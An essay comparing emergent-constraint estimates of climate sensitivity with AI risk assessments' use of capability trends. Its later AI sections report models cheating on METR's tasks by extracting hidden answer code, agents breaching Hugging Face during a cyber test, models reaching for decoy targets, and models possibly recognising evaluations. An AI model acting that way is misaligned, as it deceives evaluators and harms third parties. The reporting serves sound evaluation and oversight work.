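Dividing Ψ by σ restores the correlation (0.77 in CMIP5 and 0.71 in CMIP6), and the team takes this as support for the theory. But part of the correlation is built in, which weakens that support. The team calculated σ using each model's λ, which comes from the same quadrupled-CO2 simulation as the model's ECS. Nobody knows how to measure σ for the real Earth, so the corrected relationship can't be used to estimate Earth's sensitivity.

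The 2024 study also shows how much a published correlation can depend on chance. Modelling groups often run the historical simulation several times, and the runs differ in their random weather. Williamson and colleagues picked one run per model at random and repeated this 1,000 times. For the same 15 CMIP5 models, the correlation between Ψ and ECS ranged from 0.14 to 0.82, with an average of 0.59. The 0.77 published in 2018 is towards the top of that range, although it came from a slightly different set of models and years.

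### Why the warming trend held up better

Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen used warming since the 1970s to estimate an ECS of 2.83 degrees from CMIP5, and Nijsse and colleagues used it to estimate 2.6 degrees from CMIP6. The IPCC counted the second result as confirmation of the first. From CMIP5 to CMIP6, the average model sensitivity rose by half a degree and the estimates from the eleven constraints rose by 0.4, while the warming-based estimate fell by 0.2.

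The sensitive new models also simulate rapid warming over recent decades. Nijsse (2020), in *Theory-based emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, found that many CMIP6 models warm at rates inconsistent with the observed trend. The sensitive models need not raise the fitted line, because global temperature also responds to the Southern Ocean clouds that the subtropical constraints miss.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Cox and colleagues also used global temperature. The difference may lie in what drives the temperature. Greenhouse gases have caused most of the recent warming, and their forcing is fairly well known and similar across models. The random forcing behind year-to-year variability differs between models by a factor of two or more, and nobody can measure it. Aerosol forcing also varies between models, but Nijsse argues that greenhouse warming increasingly outweighs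 it. If she is right, the constraint should improve as the record gets longer.

Williamson and colleagues expect constraints to last when the observable and the target are nearly the same quantity. Their examples include the snow constraint and the use of past warming to estimate the transient climate response (TCR). ECS is less directly related to recent warming than TCR is.

The replication is encouraging but not exact, because the CMIP5 study used warming from 1970 to 2005 and the CMIP6 study used warming from 1975 to 2019. A new ensemble also cannot show whether the pattern effect has made both estimates too low.

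### What should count as confirmation?

Like Hall and colleagues in 2019, the WCRP reviewers considered a constraint confirmed only if its mechanism had been verified and it had succeeded in new models. Later tests suggest that meeting one of these conditions is not enough. The snow constraint meets both, but most constraints on ECS meet at most one.

Volodin's constraint, which compares cloud in the tropics with cloud at southern mid-latitudes, was the only one of the five older constraints to pass clearly in CMIP5, and it is among the better performers in CMIP6. But Caldwell and colleagues call its physical reasoning dubious, because winds and circulation shape the pattern of cloud as much as sea temperature does. Their analysis supported the proposed explanations for only four of nineteen constraints. One of those four, based on air mixing resolved by the model grid, explains only 3% of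 the variation in CMIP6.

Success in a new ensemble is also weaker evidence for a constraint than it seems, because most CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models. A constraint can also fail even though its physics is right. If every modelling group corrected its model to match a known constraint, the models would no longer differ in the observable and the correlation would vanish. Caldwell and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains the failures they found.

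### The case that the caution went too far

One criticism of the WCRP review is that it gave failed and successful constraints equal weight. Bretherton and Caldwell's first attempt at a better method, in 2020, assumes that ECS and all the observables jointly follow a bell curve, which amounts to fitting one regression with several observables. It therefore splits the weight between constraints that carry the same information. Schlund and colleagues report that, for CMIP3 and CMIP5, this method gave a best estimate above the models' average, much like the individual constraints, but with a narrower range. They recommend such methods because many processes contribute to sensitivity.

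The method answers the objection that nobody knew how to combine overlapping constraints. But the narrower range it produces depends on correlations in the older models, and most of those correlations are weaker in CMIP6.

The reviewers' width of 0.6 W/m² per degree is easier to criticize. Assuming a forcing of 4.0 W/m², the average error of a single constraint in the refits by Schlund and colleagues corresponds to an error in λ of about 0.25 for CMIP5 and 0.30 for CMIP6. Even in CMIP6, where the correlations had collapsed, the calculated error was only half the reviewers' figure. But Schlund and colleagues expect their errors to be too small, partly because they used only one set of observations for each constraint. They also used the standard regression assumptions that Williamson and Sansom criticize. The tests clearly support an error well above the 0.14 inferred from the constraints'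 agreement with one another, but they don't establish how far above.

In their 2021 review, Williamson and colleagues defend the method by arguing that good constraints start from physical principles. The snow constraint is their best case. They also cite the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which links a system's random variations to its response to external forcing. That theorem underlies the constraint from Cox and colleagues, so it now looks like a poor example for estimating ECS. Still, because the theory was explicit, the same researchers could identify the assumption that failed. They could not do this for most of the other ten constraints, which have no simple theoretical model to check.

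Williamson and colleagues also think emergent constraints can be useful without providing a trustworthy range for ECS. If a relationship comes from physics that the models share, an observation can show modellers which part of a model to correct, and correcting it should bring the models' projections closer together. For example, a model that underestimates the snow feedback each spring probably underestimates it under climate change too.

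## Has the combined estimate held up since 2021?

The upper limit has held up better than the lower one. In 2022 Lewis reran the WCRP calculation with different statistical methods and revised inputs, and the median sensitivity fell from 3.1 degrees to 2.16. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) surveyed this and other new work and argued that the published ranges are still approximately valid. Lewis replied in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025), which lists how far each of his changes moved the result. Sherwood led the WCRP review, so he and Lewis are both defending their own earlier work.

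### What Lewis changed

The WCRP reviewers used a prior that made all values of λ equally probable. Lewis replaced it with a Jeffreys prior, calculated from how informative the data should be at each possible sensitivity. He prefers such "objective" priors because they are designed so that, over many uses, a 90% range contains the true value about 90% of the time. Sherwood and Forest think a probability is more useful to decision-makers if it expresses what an expert expects and would bet on.

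Lewis also found a fault in the reviewers' likelihoods for the historical and palaeoclimate evidence. Their procedure drew random values for every uncertain input except the temperature change, which it calculated from the others. In his *Final response to the Editor re manuscript egusphere-2025-1179* (2025), Lewis reports that calculating a different input instead, which should make no difference, changed the likelihood radically. In a public comment on the preprint, Lewis (2025), *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, Sherwood accepted that the sampling was "probably not optimal". Both agree that the fault hardly affects the combined estimate.

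These statistical changes made the range slightly higher and wider. The fall came from the inputs, which Lewis changed one group at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Median S (degrees) | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| WCRP review as published | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
| New prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23 | 2.3–5.05 |
| Carbon dioxide forcing, and the ratio of ECS to S | 2.82 | 1.95–4.35 |
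| IPCC figures for past warming and for forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 | 1.85–4.1 |
| Ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.51 | 1.7–3.9 |
| Pliocene temperature and ice-sheet ratios | 2.36 | 1.65–3.65 |
| Planck and cloud feedbacks | 2.19 | 1.55–3.3 |
| Historical pattern effect | 2.15 | 1.55–3.25 |
| Historical aerosol forcing | 2.16 | 1.55–3.2 |

Lewis's final 66% range is 1.75 to 2.7 degrees, which barely overlaps with the WCRP review's 2.6 to 3.9. The review put the chance that sensitivity is below 2.3 degrees at 5%, and Lewis puts it at more than 50%.

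Sherwood and Forest had attributed the fall in the median mostly to Lewis's smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling. The breakdown Lewis added at Sherwood's request shows that this was wrong, since those two changes together lowered the median by 0.03 degrees. Dropping the historical evidence altogether would also have left his median unchanged. Sherwood conceded in his comment that the article might have been mistaken on this point.

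### The dispute over carbon dioxide forcing

The biggest step in the table, from 3.23 to 2.82 degrees, depends mainly on the difference between a curve and the straight line fitted to it. The reviewers defined S by a straight line fitted to 150 years of a simulation, and then calculated it by dividing the forcing by the feedback parameter. In almost all models the feedback weakens over those years, so the points follow a curve and the fitted line starts too low.

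Suppose the true forcing in a model is 4.0 W/m², but the fitted line starts at 3.44 and has a slope of −1.20. S is defined as the warming at which the line reaches zero, which here is 3.44/1.20, or 2.9 degrees. Dividing the true forcing by the same slope gives 3.3 degrees, which is 16% too high. Lewis found an error of about this size across 26 climate models, so he multiplied the forcing by 0.86 when estimating S from process and historical evidence.

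Sherwood objected that the review inferred both its forcing and its feedbacks from equilibrium responses, and that the correction therefore creates an inconsistency instead of removing one. As a check, he pointed out that the review's process estimate of 3.1 degrees matches the median of the climate models. Lewis answered by quoting the review's statement that its feedback estimates are meant to apply to the 150 years after an increase in carbon dioxide.

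Lewis has the better argument here. The match with the models is weak support because, by Sherwood's own account, it comes from a slightly stronger feedback and a slightly stronger forcing that cancel out. The seventeen emergent constraints also fit Lewis's account, since their average λ and average S are consistent only if the forcing is below the reviewers' 4.0 W/m².

However, part of this step lowers S without lowering the long-term warming, because the reviewers put ECS 6% above S and Lewis puts it 13.5% above. With these ratios, the step lowers the median ECS only from about 3.4 to 3.2 degrees. His final median corresponds to an ECS of about 2.45 degrees, just below the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4, and his 5–95% range to about 1.8 to 3.6. Lewis still disagrees with the IPCC, but by less than comparing 2.16 with 3 suggests.

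### Was the new evidence one-sided?

Sherwood's more serious charge is that Lewis adopted IPCC values where they lowered the estimate and rejected them where they would have raised it. Lewis replied that the direction of a revision is irrelevant if the new value is better. That is true of any single revision, but nearly all of his changes to the inputs lower the estimate, so it matters whether he left out evidence that would raise it.

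Lewis seems to have done so for clouds. He cut the total cloud feedback from 0.45 to 0.27 W/m² per degree because a newer satellite analysis found a weaker response from low clouds. But he kept the review's figure of −0.20 for anvil clouds, while Sherwood, citing several studies from 2024, says researchers no longer think the high-cloud feedback is negative. Ceppi and Nowack (2021) found even less feedback from low clouds than Lewis assumes and still arrived at almost the same total as the WCRP review.

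Setting the anvil feedback to zero in the review's sum would change λ from −1.30 to −1.10 and raise the process estimate from 3.1 to 3.6 degrees. In the bell-curve approximation used earlier, the combined median would rise to about 3.3 degrees, a bigger shift than the seventeen emergent constraints produced. A zero anvil feedback would also weaken a main reason for distrusting those constraints, that models may lack the cooling effect of anvil clouds.

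Cloud feedback does not explain most of the gap. If Lewis restores the review's cloud feedback and keeps his other changes, his median rises only to 2.28 degrees. Restoring the review's pattern effect and aerosol forcing as well gives 2.34 degrees, with a 5–95% range of 1.65 to 3.6. Defending 3.1 degrees requires disputing the forcing correction, the IPCC's historical figures or the revised estimates for past climates, and Sherwood says little about the last of these in the comment.

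The evidence on the pattern effect has moved towards Lewis's estimate. To correct for the effect, the review added 0.5 W/m² per degree to the historical feedback parameter, while Lewis added 0.35. Modak and Mauritsen (2023) averaged over seven records of sea surface temperature and found 0.30. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025), who both co-wrote the review, accept that it relied on the record with the largest pattern effect and may have set the correction too high and too confidently. With the IPCC's historical inputs, the review's correction gives a sensitivity of 3.7 degrees, 0.35 gives 3.2 and 0.30 gives 3.1.

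Sherwood cites other studies that find large pattern effects, but Lewis points out that none estimates the effect over the whole period since the nineteenth century. The pattern effect can be strong in recent decades even if its average since 1870 is modest.

### Colder ice ages and a growing energy imbalance

The WCRP review based its upper limit for sensitivity mainly on evidence from past climates, and estimates of the ice-age cooling still conflict. The review's estimate was 5 degrees, with a 95% range of 3 to 7. Tierney and colleagues (2020) estimated 6.1 degrees, with a range of only 5.7 to 6.5. Marvel and Webb applied the same simple energy budget to both sets of evidence, assuming that feedbacks were the same in the ice age as today. The review's figures gave a sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 degrees, and Tierney's gave 2.6 to 4.7.

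Tierney's estimate may be too cold and too confident because it relies on a single climate model. Lewis used a smaller cooling, the same as the best estimate that Annan and colleagues published in 2022 using a method meant to avoid this problem.

Another revision concerns the pattern effect during the ice age. The reviewers had raised their ice-age estimate because they assumed that feedbacks restrain temperature changes more strongly in a cold climate. Cooper and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, and Lewis notes that their adjustment would significantly lower both his ice-age estimate and the review's. A blog post by justdean, *Climate Sensitivity*, gives Cooper and colleagues' corrected range as 2.1 to 4.1 degrees and contrasts it with the 4.8 ± 1.2 degrees that Hansen and colleagues (2023) derived largely from the end of the last ice age without such a correction.

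If Cooper and colleagues are right, past climates support a lower upper limit on climate sensitivity than the WCRP review estimated. The IPCC's upper limit of 5 degrees would then depend less on emergent constraints, but low values would be harder to exclude.

Satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance count against low estimates of climate sensitivity. According to justdean, Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that CMIP6 models with low sensitivities do not reproduce the trend in the imbalance from 2001 to 2023. The mismatch is clearest when reflected sunlight and outgoing infrared radiation are compared separately.

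This is evidence against those models, but it is harder to turn into a limit on the real climate. Sherwood and Forest wrote a year earlier that scientists know the current imbalance surprisingly well but not how to infer sensitivity from it, mainly because the forcing is so uncertain. Using the models' sensitivities to interpret the trend would also resemble an emergent constraint, and would likewise depend on whatever errors the models share.

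### Was multiplying the evidence sound?

A combined estimate can be calculated correctly and still understate the uncertainty. Suppose one line of evidence gives a λ of −1.0 and another gives −1.7, each with an error of 0.3. Multiplying the two bell curves gives −1.35 with an error of 0.21. Two lines that both gave −1.35, with the same errors of 0.3, would produce the same result, so the combined error doesn't depend on whether the lines agree.

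Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem. Because the real likelihood curves are irregular, conflict between lines of evidence can even narrow the combined estimate. In the review's data, the historical likelihood peaks near −1.0, while the ice-age likelihood peaks near −1.7 if feedbacks were the same then as now. Allowing feedbacks to differ brings the two peaks closer together. The combined evidence favours the model with differing feedbacks by 1.33 to 1, but with Tierney's ice-age figures it slightly favours the simpler model with constant feedbacks. Ratios this close to one settle very little, so the choice between the models still depends on judgement.

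For the next community assessment, Marvel and Webb want such judgements written down before anyone calculates a result. They make three recommendations:

- Organizers should combine published estimates with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that studies differ by more than their stated errors.
- Organizers should choose the equations that connect the evidence to λ in advance. If they cannot agree on one set, they should average over several, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better.
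- Each expert should state a prior. All experts start with equal weight, and those whose priors fit the evidence badly lose influence.

The first choice alone can change the answer greatly. For the ice-age cooling, a random-effects analysis gives a 90% range of 4.8 to 5.9 degrees, while assuming that every study measures exactly the same thing gives 4.5 to 4.8.

These proposals deal better with disagreement than with shared errors. Marvel and Webb's formula for combining the historical and ice-age evidence assumes that the two are independent once λ is known. A random-effects analysis also assumes that the studies' individual errors are independent. If it were applied to the seventeen emergent constraints, with an error of 0.25 for each, the average λ would have an error of only about 0.06, a tenth of the width that the WCRP reviewers chose partly to allow for shared errors.

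Sherwood and Forest recommend averaging over all defensible approaches, and widening the result if the approaches might share a fault. By that standard, the lower limit of the WCRP range was probably too high. Mixing the WCRP distribution equally with Lewis's would give a median of about 2.6 degrees and a 5–95% range of roughly 1.7 to 4.3. Equal weights are arbitrary, but to keep the lower limit at 2.3, a reader would need to be very sure that Lewis is wrong.

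### Would more weight on emergent constraints have helped?

Whether giving emergent constraints more weight would have improved the estimate depends on which constraints the assessments used. More weight on the seventeen in the WCRP review would have raised its median of 3.1 degrees, which would have made it less accurate if Lewis is even partly right. Multiplying the review's main result by the four global estimates from the IPCC's list would have lowered the median to about 2.9 degrees, with a range of 2.4 to 3.7. That range is too narrow because the calculation counts the historical and ice-age evidence twice.

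Neither side of the recent dispute wants to rely on emergent constraints. Sherwood and Forest think the constraints are useful for clarifying feedbacks but cannot give a reliable probability distribution on their own, because the available models share conceptual errors and simplifications. They also object to constraints based on global temperature, which the IPCC preferred, because models may share errors in aerosol forcing and the pattern of warming.

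According to Lewis, estimates from emergent constraints, like the process and historical estimates, would be too high if warming in the eastern Pacific never catches up with warming in the west. Sherwood and Forest agree that the models' failure to reproduce the observed pattern could have very different implications for ECS, depending on its cause. They hope that progress on this problem will increase confidence in ECS by the IPCC's Seventh Assessment.

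The constraint based on recent warming has at least been steadier than the combined estimate. In the update by Boardman and colleagues, five more years of data barely changed the estimate of the transient response, while Lewis's changes to the inputs moved the combined median for S by more than a degree. But Lewis's test was more demanding, because it questioned the assumptions behind a method, while Boardman and colleagues added data to an existing one.

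## How do AI risk assessments use capability trends now?

Recent AI risk assessments differ widely in how they use capability trends. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, relied on the long-term trend when its own measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a safety policy that uses the speed of a trend as its test. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk after the model broke into well-protected software, without extrapolating from a trend.

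The capability trends in AI risk assessments are scaling extrapolations, which are forecasts that extend a line fitted against compute, time or benchmark scores. Some of these lines are fitted across models, as in an emergent constraint, and others are fitted over time.

### Predicting one ability from others

The closest counterpart to an emergent constraint comes from Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers usually find a scaling law by training many versions of a model at different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that others had already published. They found that a few capability factors, S, are enough to describe performance, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute, C, into those factors:

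S = θ log C + ν

P = σ(β·S + α)

P is the success rate on a harder task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model family has its own θ and ν, while all the models share β and α. With this method, the team could use simpler, non-agent benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on its own.

In the AI version of an emergent constraint, scores on the simple benchmarks are the observable X, performance on the harder task is the target Y, and the published models are the ensemble. Models from one family share designs and training data, so 100 models supply fewer than 100 independent data points. The AI version also has to extrapolate further, because a new frontier model tends to score higher than every model used in the fit, whereas a measurement of the real climate usually falls within the range of the climate models.

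Forecasters now often use a single factor, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that among the models METR has tested, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time doubles with about every five additional points on the index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

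Naam tested the ECI relationship against records of real research work inside AI companies. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The relationship overestimates these lengths by factors of 41 and 33, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the estimates three or four times too high. The relationship may hold for benchmark tasks but not for research, just as one air-mixing index predicted the feedback from low clouds but not climate sensitivity.

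### Time horizons

The measure behind these estimates comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR timed people on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(b × log₂(h/t))

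Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks about one-fifth as long as h.

METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend. Its stated doubling times run from 89 to 207 days, depending on which years of data it includes. The two ends of that range lead to very different forecasts:

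| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 10-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold | 2,950 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work |
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | 11.5-fold | 115 hours, or about three weeks |

The method assumes that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little improvement, but must improve much more to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase. A trend that includes the earlier step will overstate how fast the models were improving at that time.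 Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to linear, so the recent part of the trend is more reliable.

The human times are uncertain too. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time would also be wrong. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether this happened.

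Capability trends are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what a particular model can do, which is what most risk thresholds concern.

### The cyber trend that changed twice

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

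AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows how much the fit depends on any one model, but the range is a poor guide to forecasting error because the check gives no information about models that nobody has built yet. The estimate had nearly halved in three months, and the next two models were further off still.

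AISI acknowledges these limits and describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The newest points on the trend therefore depend on an artificial cap and a few tasks.

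AISI also points out that METR's data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The two organisations use different tasks but test models from many of the same companies. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for governments. Assessments that cite the same chart do not confirm one another, because they rely on the same data.

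### A failed measurement, and a verdict from the trend

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
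|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR did not say how much weight it gave each, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

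Most new models land near the trend, so this was a reasonable guess. But the trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it, and AISI had just reported two models that did. The conclusion about full automation is safer, because replacing a whole research staff is much harder than completing tasks that take a few days. Sherwood and colleagues also chose the weight of their emergent constraints by judgement, but they published the number, so readers who disagree can substitute their own.

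METR has since built harder tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

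### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

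This makes the threshold a ratio of two slopes, and estimates of that ratio rose quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with a release, that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. In November METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

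Given an estimate of 1.9 with that range, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40%, if the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The conditions, as Cotra gives them, don't include a required level of confidence, so two people who accept the same estimate can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

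The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and it attributed most of the acceleration by October to AI. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

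Some of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra shows that such a large figure could be consistent with a doubled pace. If compute is not growing faster, the research that makes training more efficient has to advance more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

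research output = √(labour × compute)

With compute fixed, labour then has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates today's figure at about 10.

The match with 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the square root is an assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, a factor of three to five would be enough. The figure of 12 also comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found people poorly calibrated on such questions. It judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

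METR reviewed the next risk report, from August, more favourably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What decided the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability in a dangerous field. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

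In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on Astra's strong results in preliminary tests, it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the final decision and the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

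Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that, when someone opened a file, escaped the sandbox (the barrier around web content) and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A working exploit is direct evidence of the ability in question and doesn't depend on a fitted line. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It wrote only that its evidence "all together" led to the conclusion, and gave no rule for how many successes are enough.

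This kind of evidence is much better for showing that a model has a capability than for showing that it lacks one. If Astra had failed, the reason might have been that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. In AISI's simulated attacks on corporate networks, models were probably still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap in its time-horizon tests. Ruling out a capability therefore takes a different kind of argument, often one based on trends, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

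OpenAI later applied its framework to a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model it had released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Trials and real work

Some studies measure what people achieve with AI rather than how AI performs on a test. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent four people and five people.

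Such small numbers cannot rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95% range for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers, but it cannot show that they gave no help.

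AISI reported a much larger effect on an earlier step. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying it out take different skills. An assessor who saw only the protocol result would probably have overestimated the effect on laboratory work. But a laboratory trial takes months, so the models it tests are out of date by the time anyone can use the results.

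Records of ordinary work appear faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A time horizon averages over such differences.

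The table partly supports the trend that Naam criticises. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did on tasks half as long in March. Interpolating between the rows suggests that the horizon doubled about twice in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. Naam found much slower growth between June and October at 80% success. The low success rates support Naam's view of how capable the agents are, but the speed of progress seems to depend on how reliable the work has to be.

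### Incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed directly, without any need for a trend, that such an attack was possible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites increased uncertainty after disclosures about how Anthropic's models behaved in cyber evaluations.

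Incidents are hard to turn into a rate, because outsiders rarely know how many times a model could have misbehaved. So OpenAI recreated the conditions with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. Mowshowitz considers it highly aware of when it is being evaluated, and its successor showed more signs of this awareness.

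A clean record is similarly ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The likelihood of a clean record is high both if a model behaves well and if it hides its misbehaviour well, so the record does little to distinguish the two.

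## Should AI risk assessments discount extrapolations in the same way?

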